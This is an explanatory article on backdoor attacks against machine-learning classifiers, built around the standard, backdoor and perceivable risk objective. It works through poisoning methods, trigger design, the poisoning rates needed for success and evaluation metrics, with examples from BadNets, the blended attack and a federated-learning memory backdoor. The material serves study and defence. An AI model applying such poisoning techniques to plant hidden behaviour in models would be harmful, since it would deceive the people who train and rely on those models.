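# Backdoor attacks on machine-learning models as an optimisation problem: standard risk, backdoor risk and perceivable risk

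## What a backdoor attack is and who controls what

A backdoor attack plants hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input carries a certain pattern, it gives an output that the attacker chose. The name comes from computer security, where a backdoor is a concealed way into a program, such as a password that only the intruder knows. Someone could in principle find and read the code for a program's backdoor, whereas a trained model's backdoor is mixed in with everything else the model has learned, in its parameters, the (often millions of) numbers that training adjusts.

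Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". It learns from a training set, a collection of examples that already have labels. Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step until its answers on those examples mostly match the labels. Training does not check whether the labels are right, and people who build models routinely take data, computing services and even finished models from strangers.

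### A patch in the corner

*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, illustrates the attack with a model that reads handwritten digits. The attacker takes some of the training images, stamps a small black square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changes their labels to 0. The training set now contains stamped 7s, 3s and other digits, all labelled 0, among a much larger number of untouched images. The victim trains a classifier on the whole set in the usual way.

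The model learns from the untouched images to classify digits by their shape. In the stamped images, shape doesn't predict the label and the only common feature is the square, so the model reduces its training error by learning that the square means 0. A modern neural network has enough capacity to learn both rules. The trained model therefore classifies a new, unmarked 7 as a 7, but classifies the same 7 as a 0 if it has a square in the corner.

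The square is the trigger, written t. If x is an ordinary image, then G_t(x), or x′ for short, is the same image with the trigger applied. A poisoned sample is a training example that the attacker altered to plant the backdoor. An attacked sample is an input given to the finished model with the trigger applied. The two may look identical, but whoever curates the data has a chance to spot poisoned samples, and whoever runs the model has a chance to spot attacked ones. The target label is the output the attacker wants. It is usually written S(y) because it can depend on the true label y. In the digit example, S(y) is 0 for every y. In another common version, the target is the next digit up, so S(7) is 8.

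Three numbers describe such an attack. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set. Benign accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the backdoored model classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that receive the target label. Researchers compute attack success rate in different ways. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) counts only triggered images whose true label differs from the target, while the formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes all test images. With ten equally common classes, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 10% under the second formula, because a tenth of the images already belong to the target class.

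Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested the digit attack in *BadNets*, using a single bright pixel instead of the black square. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong target digit. A clean network classified 99.5% of ordinary images correctly. The backdoor raised the error on ordinary images by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the triggered images were not given the target label.

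The attack also works on photographs, which are harder to classify than digits. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) repeated the patch attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. A clean model reached 94.7% accuracy. With 5% of the training set poisoned, benign accuracy was 94.5% and attack success was 100%. With only 0.3% poisoned, or 150 images, benign accuracy matched the clean model's 94.7% and attack success was still 100%. A buyer who tests the model on ordinary images therefore sees nothing wrong. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the same 0.3% poisoning rate gave a lower attack success rate of 86.7%.

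### Dirty labels and clean labels

The stamped 7 with the label 0 is easy to spot because anyone who looks at it can see the label is wrong. Researchers call this a dirty-label attack. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes dirty-label poisoning as the most widely used model for evaluating backdoors.

Turner and colleagues measured how much wrong labels help expose an attack. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, hid 100 poisoned samples in a training set of 50,000, and ranked the images in that set by how poorly their labels matched the classifier's predictions. The roughly 300 worst matches included about 20 of the poisoned samples, whereas a random draw of 300 would include fewer than one on average. The method misses most of the poisoned samples, but a curator could recognise the attack from 20 images wrongly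 labelled as birds, for example, that all have the same mark in the corner.

In a clean-label attack the poisoned samples keep labels that fit them. Stamping the square only on genuine 0s and leaving their labels alone is the simplest version, but it barely works. When Turner and colleagues restricted the patch attack to images of the target class, only one class exceeded 50% attack success even at 25% poisoning. The model can already recognise a genuine 0 by its shape, so learning the square improves its predictions little. They therefore made the content of the poisoned images harder for the model to recognise, while keeping the label plausible to a human, so that the trigger became the easier feature to learn.

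The term "clean-label" has two slightly different meanings. Turner and colleagues require the poisoned samples to look correctly labelled to a person. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term for attacks in which the attacker can supply examples but not labels. Malware detection is a natural example of the NIST definition, since an attacker can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence service while antivirus software assigns the labels.

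Under either definition, the restriction usually puts the attacker at a disadvantage. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, and measurements by Tajalli and colleagues suggest they are also less reliable. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a clean-label attack named Narcissus succeeded 98.9% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 13.6% on Imagenette.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

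Adversarial examples are inputs, such as images, that someone has altered slightly so that an honestly trained model gets them wrong. Gu and colleagues call them "bugs in non-malicious models". The attacker has no hand in training and has to search for an existing flaw, typically by querying the model many times and adjusting the alteration based on its outputs. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with training and later applies a pattern they already know, without having to search for one.

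A universal adversarial perturbation is a single alteration that works on many different images, so it looks much like a backdoor trigger. The difference is that it exploits a weakness the model learned from clean data.

NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data, while Li and colleagues list the inference stage, when the finished model is in use, as outside the attacker's control. These descriptions seem to conflict, but they can both be right. Somebody has to put the trigger on the input, but they can do so without touching the software that processes it, for example by wearing a particular pair of glasses in front of a camera.

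Data poisoning means tampering with training data, and most backdoor attacks are a form of it. An older form aims to make the model worse overall. In NIST's example, spam messages contain words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on them starts to block legitimate mail too. The victim usually notices such damage because it lowers the model's ordinary accuracy figures. A backdoor leaves those figures almost unchanged. A third variety, targeted poisoning, also preserves overall accuracy but makes the model fail on a few specific inputs chosen in advance. It uses no trigger, so the attacker can't extend the failure to new inputs at will.

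It is hard to say how often these attacks happen outside laboratories. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. The incidents it describes are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and a case of mislabelled ransomware on the VirusTotal service, and it doesn't mention a trigger in any of them.

### Who controls what

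The two papers that opened the field in 2017 describe quite different attackers. In Gu and colleagues' paper, the attacker is the cloud provider that trains the model. The user sends the provider a network design and a dataset and gets back a set of parameters, an arrangement known as machine learning as a service. The user then checks the model's accuracy on held-out images and accepts it if it scores high enough. During training, the provider can do anything except change the design.

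That last restriction makes the result more surprising. An attacker free to redesign the system could add a second network to detect the trigger and override the first. BadNets showed that a single network with an unmodified architecture can do both jobs, given the right parameters. Gu and colleagues also trained a traffic-sign detector to treat a yellow square as the trigger, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

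*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, such as an insider on a data-collection team, who can add a few training samples but knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. The attack targeted face recognition models trained on around 600,000 images. Adding 57 photographs with a pair of sunglasses drawn on them was enough for the attack to succeed over 90% of the time.

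The same paper introduced what is now called the blended attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image instead of stamping a patch on it, so that a person looking through the data is unlikely to notice. The attack needed more poisoned samples (115 for a success rate above 80%), but hiding them was an explicit aim, which it had not been in BadNets. Chen and colleagues also let the pattern be fainter in the poisoned samples than in the images used to trigger the backdoor, so the two need not look alike.

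Li and colleagues sort the situations by what the victim gets from outside sources. In the table, "training schedule" means the settings and procedure of training, and "inference pipeline" means the steps an input goes through once the model is in use.

| What comes from outside | What the attacker can change | What the defender can change |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Training set | Training set, training schedule, model, inference pipeline |
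| Training platform | Training set, training schedule | Trained model, inference pipeline |
| Finished model | Training set, training schedule, model | Inference pipeline, and the model only if its files are available |

The attacker has more control in each successive row of the table, and the defender has less. A dishonest platform or model supplier can therefore also carry out an attack that needs only the dataset. A defence that needs only the inference pipeline is usable in all three situations.

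The last row covers attackers who never poison data. Tajalli and colleagues tested one such method, DFBA, which modifies a model's parameters directly and so has no poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 it reached 100% attack success with 94.3% benign accuracy. The row also covers models that the victim later retrains. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored detector for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish ones. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs, slightly more than a clean counterpart's 72.7%. The backdoor survived in weakened form, reducing accuracy to 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

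Attackers and defenders differ in what they know as well as in what they control. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which studies the situation in the first row, assumes a defender who runs the whole of training but doesn't know whether the dataset is poisoned and has no additional samples to compare it with. Attackers in the same row also vary in what they know. The one in Corallo and colleagues' experiments supplies data without knowing the victim's architecture, while Turner and colleagues generally assume full knowledge of the architecture and the training procedure, on the grounds that most people use the same standard ones.

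## The three risks and the combined objective

Attackers differ in what they control and know, but most want a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs, gives their chosen output when the trigger is present, and was trained on data that doesn't look suspicious. Li and colleagues express each aim as a risk, a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker wants to keep low. They combine the three risks into a weighted sum, which the attacker tries to minimise. Their formula is for attacks that poison the training data of image classifiers.

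### The definitions

Let x be an image and y its true label. A model with parameters w outputs f_w(x), a list of K numbers between 0 and 1 that act as probabilities, one for each possible label. The model's answer, C(x), is the label with the highest number.

As before, x′ = G_t(x) is the image with the trigger t applied, and S(y) is the target label. The detector D returns 1 for an image that a person or a program recognises as malicious, and 0 otherwise.

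The rest is standard notation. I{…} is an indicator, which equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. E[…] is an expected value, here the average over all the image–label pairs that the source of the data could produce. The risks are:

- Standard risk: R_s = E[I{C(x) ≠ y}]
- Backdoor risk: R_b = E[I{C(x′) ≠ S(y)}]
- Perceivable risk: R_p = E[D(x′)]

The standard risk, R_s, is the error rate on ordinary images. The backdoor risk, R_b, is the rate at which the trigger fails to produce the target label. Any other label counts as a failure, even if it is wrong, so if the target is 0 and the model reads a stamped 7 as a 1, the attack has failed. The perceivable risk, R_p, is the share of altered images that the detector catches.

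The combined objective is:

minimise over t and w: R_s(D_t − D_s) + λ1·R_b(D_s) + λ2·R_p(D_s)

The brackets show which data each risk applies to. D_t is the original, benign training set (the subscript stands for "training", not the trigger). D_s is the subset the attacker chooses to poison, and D_t − D_s is the rest. The attacker picks t from a set of permitted triggers, T. The weights λ1 and λ2 are zero or more.

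D_s contains the images as they were before the attack. x′ contains the trigger, and S(y) gives the target label. The victim receives the untouched images in D_t − D_s together with the altered pairs (x′, S(y)).

### Counting the risks in a small dataset

Suppose a training set has 100 handwritten digits, ten of each. The attacker takes one image of each digit, stamps the black square on all ten and labels them 0, so the poisoning rate is 10%. The victim trains a model, and the counts come out as follows:

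- The model misreads 3 of the 90 untouched images, so R_s = 3/90, or about 0.03.
- It labels 8 of the 10 stamped images as 0, so R_b = 2/10 = 0.20.
- A curator who looks through the data picks out 3 of the 10 stamped images, so R_p = 3/10 = 0.30.

With both weights set to 1, the total is 0.53.

Suppose the attacker replaces the square with a faint pattern. The model makes the same 3 errors on untouched images, the trigger fails on 4 of the 10 poisoned images, and the curator finds none of the 10. The total is 0.03 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.43. The faint pattern works less often than the square but has a lower total, so it is the better solution under this objective. Halving λ2 would reverse the order, because the square's total would fall to 0.38.

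This sum doesn't count the curator's false alarms. R_p averages only over poisoned images, so a curator who rejected every image in the dataset would score 1, the maximum.

### From counts to losses

Counting gives R_s and R_b, but gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, can't minimise these counts directly. It calculates how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the objective. Slight changes to the parameters usually leave the counts unchanged, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

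If the model gives a stamped 7 a probability of 0.40 for the label 0 and 0.60 for the label 7, the attack has failed on this image and the indicator in R_b is 1. A small adjustment to the parameters might raise 0.40 to 0.45. This brings the attack closer to success, but the indicator is still 1 and its gradient is zero. Once the probability passes 0.50, the indicator jumps to 0, and its gradient is undefined at the jump.

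This is why, as Li and colleagues note, a surrogate loss usually replaces the indicators in R_s and R_b in practice. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted label, which is y for an ordinary image and S(y) for a triggered one. In the example, cross-entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.80 as the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.45, so gradient descent on this loss pushes the probability up.

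A low average cross-entropy guarantees a low error rate. When the model picks a wrong label, the wanted label has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that example is at least 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). The error rate is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69.

The surrogate objective and the error count can still rank models differently, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. An image whose wanted label has a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6, about five times as much as the stamped 7 did at 0.40, although each counts as one error. The model that minimises the surrogate may therefore not have the best error count, and a value of λ1 that suits one objective may not suit the other. Turner and colleagues use this unevenness in their clean-label attack. With typical losses, images that the model handles badly have more influence on training,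 so a poisoned image that is hard to recognise has a large effect on the trained model.

The detector D is also a yes-or-no function, so an attacker optimising against it faces the same difficulty. If D is a person, there is no formula to approximate, so attackers need a numerical stand-in, such as the size of the change to the pixels.

### A version for triggers without images

*Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2026) restates the objective with the same three weighted risks but changes several details, some of them because of the attack it describes. The attack targets federated learning, in which many devices train one shared model but each keeps its own data. A compromised server sends the devices training code that secretly makes the model memorise their images. The attacker later gives the model an index, a code that identifies one image, one patch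 of it and one colour channel, and the model returns that patch. By going through the indices, the attacker can reassemble whole images.

The survey's formula for R_b gives the model x′, an image with the trigger on it, whereas the restatement gives it the trigger alone. This is the most important of the changes. Using the trigger alone suits the memory backdoor, where the index is the entire query and there is no host image. It would be wrong for the digit attack, because the input would be a black square with no digit, and a model could learn to classify a bare square as 0 while still classifying a stamped 7 as 7. The survey's version is correct for patches and blended patterns.

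Luzon and colleagues also replace the survey's indicator functions with a general loss. This changes little for classifiers, which are trained with a surrogate loss anyway, but it is necessary for the memory backdoor. There the output is a patch of pixels, and a nearly perfect copy is almost as useful to the attacker as a perfect one, so they score reconstructions by how far the pixel values differ from the original.

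The survey replaces a subset of the training images with poisoned versions, whereas Luzon and colleagues keep all the clean data and add a set of poisoned samples, D*. Chen and colleagues defined their poisoned training set this way in 2017, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) does the same for language models, adding a set of triggered prompts to a set of clean ones. The choice has little effect on the poisoning rate. Ten poisoned images make up 10% of a set of 100 if they replace clean ones and 9.1% of a set of 110 if they are added, and at realistic poisoning rates the gap almost vanishes. The difference in the access an attacker needs is more important. An outsider who can submit data can add samples, but replacing them requires the power to edit or delete what others have collected.

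The restatement minimises over t only, while the survey minimises over t and w. Leaving out w makes sense for an attacker who supplies only data, because that attacker influences the parameters only indirectly, through the victim's training. A dishonest training provider can choose w as well. The memory backdoor is closer to the provider's case, since the attacker fixes the indexing scheme in advance and the malicious code then works by changing w, so the survey's version describes it better. Li and colleagues allow for both situations by noting that an attacker may optimise t and w together or separately.

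Luzon and colleagues' attack objective balances two tasks, the model's ordinary work and memorisation, with a single weight, λ. *Shared Latent Structures* also uses one weight to balance a loss for clean behaviour against a loss for the backdoor. Neither objective has a separate term for detectability, and leaving it out is reasonable only if nobody inspects the poisoned samples.

### Sorting attacks by their settings

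Li and colleagues use the objective to define and classify attacks. A particular choice of detector, label function or trigger set gives a recognisable family of attacks.

| What varies | One setting | The other setting |
|---|---|---|
| Detector D | D(x′) = 1: visible | D(x′) = 0: invisible |
| Labels in an invisible attack | Target label equals true label: clean-label | Target label differs from true label: dirty-label |
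| Label function S | Same target for every y: all-to-one | Different targets: all-to-all |
| Trigger set T | One trigger: non-optimised | Several triggers: optimised |
| Trigger across images | Same in every image: sample-agnostic | Different from image to image: sample-specific |
| Relation to the image | Added from outside: non-semantic | Part of the scene: semantic |

The black-square attack on digits is visible, all-to-one, non-optimised, sample-agnostic and non-semantic. T contains only the square, so the minimisation is over w alone. The version that maps each digit to the next one is all-to-all, with S(y) = (y + 1) mod 10, so 9 becomes 0.

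Semantic attacks fit the formula less well. In one of the survey's examples, the attacker relabels all the training images of green cars. The green colour is the trigger, so G_t adds nothing and x′ is the same image as x. Minimising R_s then trains the model to label a green car as a car, while minimising R_b trains it to give the same image a different label. The objective avoids this contradiction by excluding D_s from R_s, but only if D_s contains every green car in the training set. The conflict returns when the model is tested on new images, because each green car that activates the backdoor also counts as an ordinary error.

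The objective has no symbol for some of the survey's other categories. Li and colleagues separate digital attacks from physical ones, in which a camera photographs the trigger, and white-box attacks from black-box ones, in which the attacker can't see D_t. Attacks that edit a model's parameters directly fall outside the framework because they have no D_s, and so no poisoned samples over which to compute R_p.

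### What the perceivable risk covers

The survey's glossary distinguishes poisoned samples, which are used in training, from attacked samples, which are given to the finished model, but its formulas use x′ for both. Li and colleagues introduce x′ as the attacked image when they define R_b, then use it again in R_p, which they describe as the detectability of the poisoned sample. The combined objective applies R_p to D_s, which suggests that R_p concerns training data. If so, a filter that screens inputs to the finished model has no effect on R_p.

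The distinction matters more when the trigger differs between training and use. Chen and colleagues allowed a fainter trigger in training than in use, and Turner and colleagues tested the same combination, because the attacker may not need to hide the trigger once the model is in use. The trigger can also change by accident. Li and colleagues report that rotation and shrinkage in physical scenes change a trigger's position and appearance enough to make existing digital attacks fail. A single G_t can't represent either case, but Chen and colleagues' notation can, because it has separate symbols for the inputs used in training and the inputs the attacker later presents.

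Another limitation is that D(x′) depends only on the image, while a curator also sees the label. In the survey's table, an image of a 7 with an invisible pattern and the label 0 counts as undetectable, with D(x′) = 0, but Li and colleagues point out that checking images against labels could expose such a sample. A detector that takes both the image and the label would be closer to what curators do.

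Xia, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *FRIB*, copy the formula for R_p but explain it as whether a poisoned sample's label matches its true label. This reverses the ranking of some attacks. A genuine 0 with a black square on it has a correct label, so its perceivable risk is zero in *FRIB*'s sense, though anyone can see the square. A 7 with an invisible pattern and the label 0 has the maximum risk in that sense but none under the survey's formula. *FRIB* presents a clean-label attack, so R_p is zero by design under its reading. The paper also describes R_s as test accuracy and R_b as attack success rate, although its formulas for both count failures.

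*AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022), a survey of satellite and aerial image analysis, keeps the original meaning of R_p but changes other notation. It uses R_b for the standard risk, R_a for the backdoor risk and C for the detector, whereas Li and colleagues use C for the classifier's answer.

Research on text classifiers suggests that one yes-or-no detector may be too coarse. *BITE* (2022) assesses poisoned text in four ways: how naturally it reads, how suspicious it looks among clean examples, how close it stays to the original meaning, and whether the original label still fits. A sample can do well on label consistency and still read badly. *BITE* also treats accuracy on clean inputs as a form of stealth, because a drop would alert the victim. In that sense, R_s captures part of an attack's detectability even when λ2 is zero.

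The survey adds to the confusion by mistakenly reversing an inequality. To show how the objective covers attacks that keep pixel changes below a limit ε, Li and colleagues set D(x′) to 1 when the distance between x′ and x is at most ε. But D = 1 means "detected", so this counts nearly unchanged images as detected and heavily altered ones as undetected. Even when corrected, this detector compares x′ with the original x, which a curator normally doesn't have. It measures how much the attacker changed the image, not whether anyone would notice.

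### Which images count towards the backdoor risk

The backdoor risk also has two unresolved issues. In the combined objective it applies to D_s, a part of the training data, but researchers report attack success on images the model has never seen. Turner and colleagues explicitly define attack success as a probability over previously unseen samples. The second issue is whether to count images that already belong to the target class.

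The made-up digit model shows how much these choices can matter. Its ten poisoned training images included one genuine 0, which the model labelled 0. Suppose a tester stamps the square on 50 new images, five of each digit. The model labels all five genuine 0s as 0, along with 27 of the other 45, so the trigger fails on 18 images.

| Backdoor risk of the same model | All triggered images | Without genuine 0s |
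|---|---|---|
| Training images in D_s | 2/10 = 0.20 | 2/9 = 0.22 |
| New images | 18/50 = 0.36 | 18/45 = 0.40 |

The lowest figure is half the highest. Part of the gap between the rows comes from memorisation, since a network can learn the right answer for a particular stamped image without learning that the square means 0. The survey defines each risk over the distribution behind a dataset. This definition supports measuring risk on new images only if D_s is a fair sample of the images on which the attacker will use the trigger.

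In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples all come from the target class, so D_s contains only genuine 0s, and R_b(D_s) measures how often the model fails to label a stamped 0 as 0. An accurate model with no backdoor would score close to zero. By this measure, even Turner and colleagues' failed baseline, the plain patch attack on target-class images, would have looked successful. For clean-label attacks, the backdoor risk therefore has to be measured on images from outside the target class, which the objective as printed doesn't require.

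Many researchers build that restriction into attack success rate, as Turner and colleagues do. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) and *BITE* count only test examples from outside the target class. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a theoretical study of binary classifiers, applies the restriction both to the poisoned samples, which the attacker draws only from the non-target class, and to the measure of success. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead runs the test dataset through the model and takes the target label as the expected output. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, divide backdoor activations by the number of triggered inputs, which leaves open whether those inputs include the target class.

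Converting between the two conventions is simple if the model still assigns target-class images to the target class when the trigger is added. The success rate on all images is p + (1 − p)·a, where p is the target class's share of the test set and a is the success rate on the other classes. With ten equal classes and a = 0.60, it is 0.64, which is 1 minus the 0.36 in the table. With two equal classes it would be 0.80, and a model with no backdoor would score 0.50, so the convention matters most for two-class tasks such as spam filtering. The two conventions give the same result for an all-to-all attack that moves every digit up by one, because no image starts out with its target label.

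For evaluation, Xu and colleagues use a looser measure than the formula. They describe attack success as the proportion of misclassified samples in a poisoned test set, so any wrong answer counts. If the digit model had read 5 of the 18 resistant images as a wrong digit other than 0, the attack's success rate on non-target images would rise from 60% to 71% by this measure, even though the attacker would not have obtained the label 0 any more often. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found significant inconsistencies in the evaluation metrics, so two published success rates may not be comparable even when the attack and the dataset are the same.

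## What the trade-off weights mean

The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much standard risk the attacker would accept to reduce the backdoor risk and the perceivable risk. The standard risk has an implicit weight of 1. If λ1 is 0.5, the attacker would accept half a percentage point more error on ordinary images in return for a backdoor that fails one percentage point less often. If λ2 is 0.5, the attacker would accept the same increase in error for the detector to catch one percentage point fewer poisoned samples. Li and colleagues require only that both weights are zero or more, and Xu and colleagues restate the objective without a rule for choosing them. In the simplest attacks, the number of poisoned samples determines λ1.

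### The weight hidden in the dataset

Suppose a training set has N images and the attacker replaces m of them with poisoned versions. The victim suspects nothing and trains in the usual way, by minimising the average loss over all N images. The N − m untouched images have an average loss of R_s. The m poisoned images carry the label S(y), so their average loss is R_b. Over the whole set:

average loss = [(N − m)·R_s + m·R_b] / N

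Taking out the factor (N − m)/N gives:

average loss = (N − m)/N × [R_s + m/(N − m)·R_b]

The factor in front is the same for every model, so the parameters that minimise the average loss also minimise the expression in square brackets. That expression is the combined objective with λ1 = m/(N − m) and λ2 = 0. Li and colleagues give these values without deriving them, and say that with a fixed trigger they reduce the objective to BadNets and the blended attack. BadNets is therefore ordinary training on a dataset that contains poisoned samples, and a victim who trains on that dataset minimises the attacker's objective without knowing it.

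In the small digit dataset from earlier, 10 of the 100 images are poisoned, so λ1 is 10/90, or about 0.11. The model misread 3 of the 90 untouched images and failed to give the target label to 2 of the 10 stamped ones, so its error over the whole training set was 5%. The formula gives the same figure: 0.9 × (3/90 + 10/90 × 0.20) = 0.05.

At realistic poisoning rates the weight is much smaller. Poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives 2,500 poisoned samples and a λ1 of 2,500/47,500, or about 0.053. Poisoning 0.3% gives 150 poisoned samples and a λ1 of 150/49,850, or about 0.003. In ordinary training, a one-point change in the backdoor's failure rate then affects the objective about as much as a 0.003-point change in ordinary error.

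If the attacker adds m poisoned samples and leaves the originals in place, as Gu and colleagues did in their digit experiments, all N clean images count towards R_s and λ1 becomes m/N. Adding 2,500 poisoned samples to 50,000 clean ones gives λ1 = 0.05.

With a weight of only 0.003, or 150 poisoned images, Tajalli and colleagues' patch attack reached 100% success on CIFAR-10. Such a small weight can be enough because the weight matters only where the risks compete. A network with enough capacity to learn both the patch and the ordinary classes can lower R_b without raising R_s. If it can bring both risks to zero, the same model is optimal for every positive λ1, however small.

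*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) considers the extreme case of a single poisoned sample among n, where λ1 is 1/(n − 1), or about 0.00002 for 50,000 images. One step of its analysis compares the ideal predictors for poisoned and clean data, which differ only at the poisoned input. A single point contributes nothing to an average over a continuous space of inputs, so the two predictors have the same error on clean data.

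The size of the weight can matter in real training, where data is limited and the optimiser is imperfect. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives bounds under which a large poisoned share damages performance on clean data and a small one gives poor performance on triggered data. In the same analysis, a larger trigger makes the attack more successful, so λ1 alone doesn't determine how well a backdoor works. Tajalli and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their patch worked less often on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rate, and therefore the same λ1.

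### Who can set λ1

If an attacker controls only the data, the poisoning rate determines λ1. Reaching λ1 = 1 would mean poisoning half the training set, which is hardly possible for an outsider. According to *(A)iSpy* (2026), real attackers who control open data sources typically control less than 0.1% of the training data, which puts λ1 below about 0.001. The victim can also lower λ1 unintentionally, for instance by discarding some of the poisoned samples as low-quality images or by collecting more clean data.

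An attacker who controls training has no such limit. A dishonest training provider could give the two losses equal weight with only 150 poisoned samples in the dataset. The attacker need not be the provider, since *(A)iSpy* shows that compromised training software can give poisoned samples far more influence than their share of the data would.

The survey's formula uses λ1 for both the weight that training applies to the poisoned samples and how much the attacker cares about the backdoor compared with ordinary accuracy. An attacker might care equally about the backdoor and ordinary accuracy (λ1 = 1) but have access to so little data that training applies a weight of 0.003.

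*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019) keeps the two apart by writing the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is training on the poisoned dataset. The outer problem's objective is the sum of the trained model's losses on n clean validation images and m triggered ones. This sum has no explicit λ1, but dividing it by n gives the average clean loss plus m/n times the average triggered loss, so m/n acts as λ1. If the validation set has ten equal classes and the attacker puts the trigger on the images of one class, m/n is 0.1. That value comes from the class sizes, so it doesn't show that the attacker considers the backdoor a tenth as important as accuracy.

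### Zero and finite values of λ2

With λ2 = 0, the objective excludes the perceivable risk, so it does not penalise a trigger that any curator would spot. Luzon and colleagues suggest this setting for automated training platforms, which may not check for triggers.

The blended attack also has λ2 = 0 in the survey's scheme, even though Chen and colleagues designed it to escape notice. They dealt with detectability by picking a faint pattern before any minimisation began. The detector's input is x′, so R_p depends on the trigger but not on the model's parameters. λ2 therefore affects the result only when the attacker is still choosing between triggers. If only one trigger is permitted, R_p is constant and no value of λ2 can change which model comes out best.

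Suppose the attacker has two triggers to choose from and knows the risks that each would lead to:

| | R_s | R_b | R_p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Trigger B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Trigger A almost always works, but the detector catches 30% of its poisoned samples. Trigger B fails more often, but the detector catches only 2% of its samples. With λ1 = 1, the totals are 0.08 + 0.30·λ2 for A and 0.19 + 0.02·λ2 for B. They are equal when 0.28·λ2 = 0.11, or λ2 ≈ 0.39. A is the better trigger below that value, and B is better above it.

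The crossover point depends on λ1 as well. In general, A is better when λ2 is less than (0.01 + 0.10·λ1)/0.28.

| λ1 | A is better when λ2 is below about |
|---|---|
| 0.003 (0.3% poisoned) | 0.037 |
| 0.053 (5% poisoned) | 0.055 |
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.8 |

At a λ2 of 0.1, an attacker therefore prefers the well-hidden trigger if λ1 is 0.053 and the more effective one if λ1 is 1. Without λ1, λ2 is a poor measure of how much an attacker cares about detection.

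### Infinite λ2 and hard limits

With a finite λ2, detection is a penalty, and the attacker will put up with it if the trigger works well enough. With λ2 = +∞, a single detected sample makes the total infinite, so the attacker can use only triggers with a perceivable risk of zero. (By convention, infinity times zero counts as zero here.) The penalty has become a constraint. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, write problems of this kind as an objective to minimise, followed by the conditions that a solution must meet. In that form, the attacker's problem is:

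minimise over t and w: R_s + λ1·R_b

subject to: R_p ≤ 0

R_p can't be negative, so the condition requires it to be exactly zero.

For a finite dataset, a large enough finite weight has the same effect. With ten poisoned images and λ1 = 1, each detected image adds λ2/10 to the total, while R_s and R_b together can't exceed 2. If λ2 is above 20, a trigger that is never detected has a lower total than any trigger detected in at least one image. This is true even if the undetected trigger is so faint that the model never responds to it.

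Li and colleagues use the infinite weight to describe bounded attacks, which keep the change to each image within a limit ε. This is where the reversed inequality in their preprint does its damage. With an infinite λ2, the printed formula forbids every small change and allows only those larger than ε, so an attacker could use a black square but not a barely visible pattern. With ‖x′ − x‖ for the size of the change, the detector should be:

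D(x′) = I{‖x′ − x‖ > ε}

Another version of the survey's text has no ε and defines D as the distance ‖x′ − x‖ itself. An infinite weight then makes the penalty infinite for any positive distance. The only permitted trigger would be one that leaves the image unchanged, so this version doesn't describe a bounded attack either.

Other work on backdoors has the inequality in the correct direction. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set, via the Maximum Achievable Misclassification Fraction Statistic* (2019) says that an imperceptible pattern usually has a size below ε. *RPP* (2026) presents a method for detecting poisoned samples and proves, under certain assumptions, that it catches any sample whose trigger is at least as large as a calculated bound. The theorem doesn't cover smaller triggers, so a real detector may not switch from 0 to 1 at a single size, as the corrected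 formula does. *RPP* adds that triggers below the bound tend to have low success rates anyway under normal settings.

The survey cites *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* as an example of a bounded attack, but the method combines a penalty with a limit. It searches for a trigger using a finite weight on the trigger's size and stops when the size reaches a threshold. The paper describes choosing the threshold as a trade-off between attack success and invisibility, so an attacker who uses a hard limit must still weigh one against the other.

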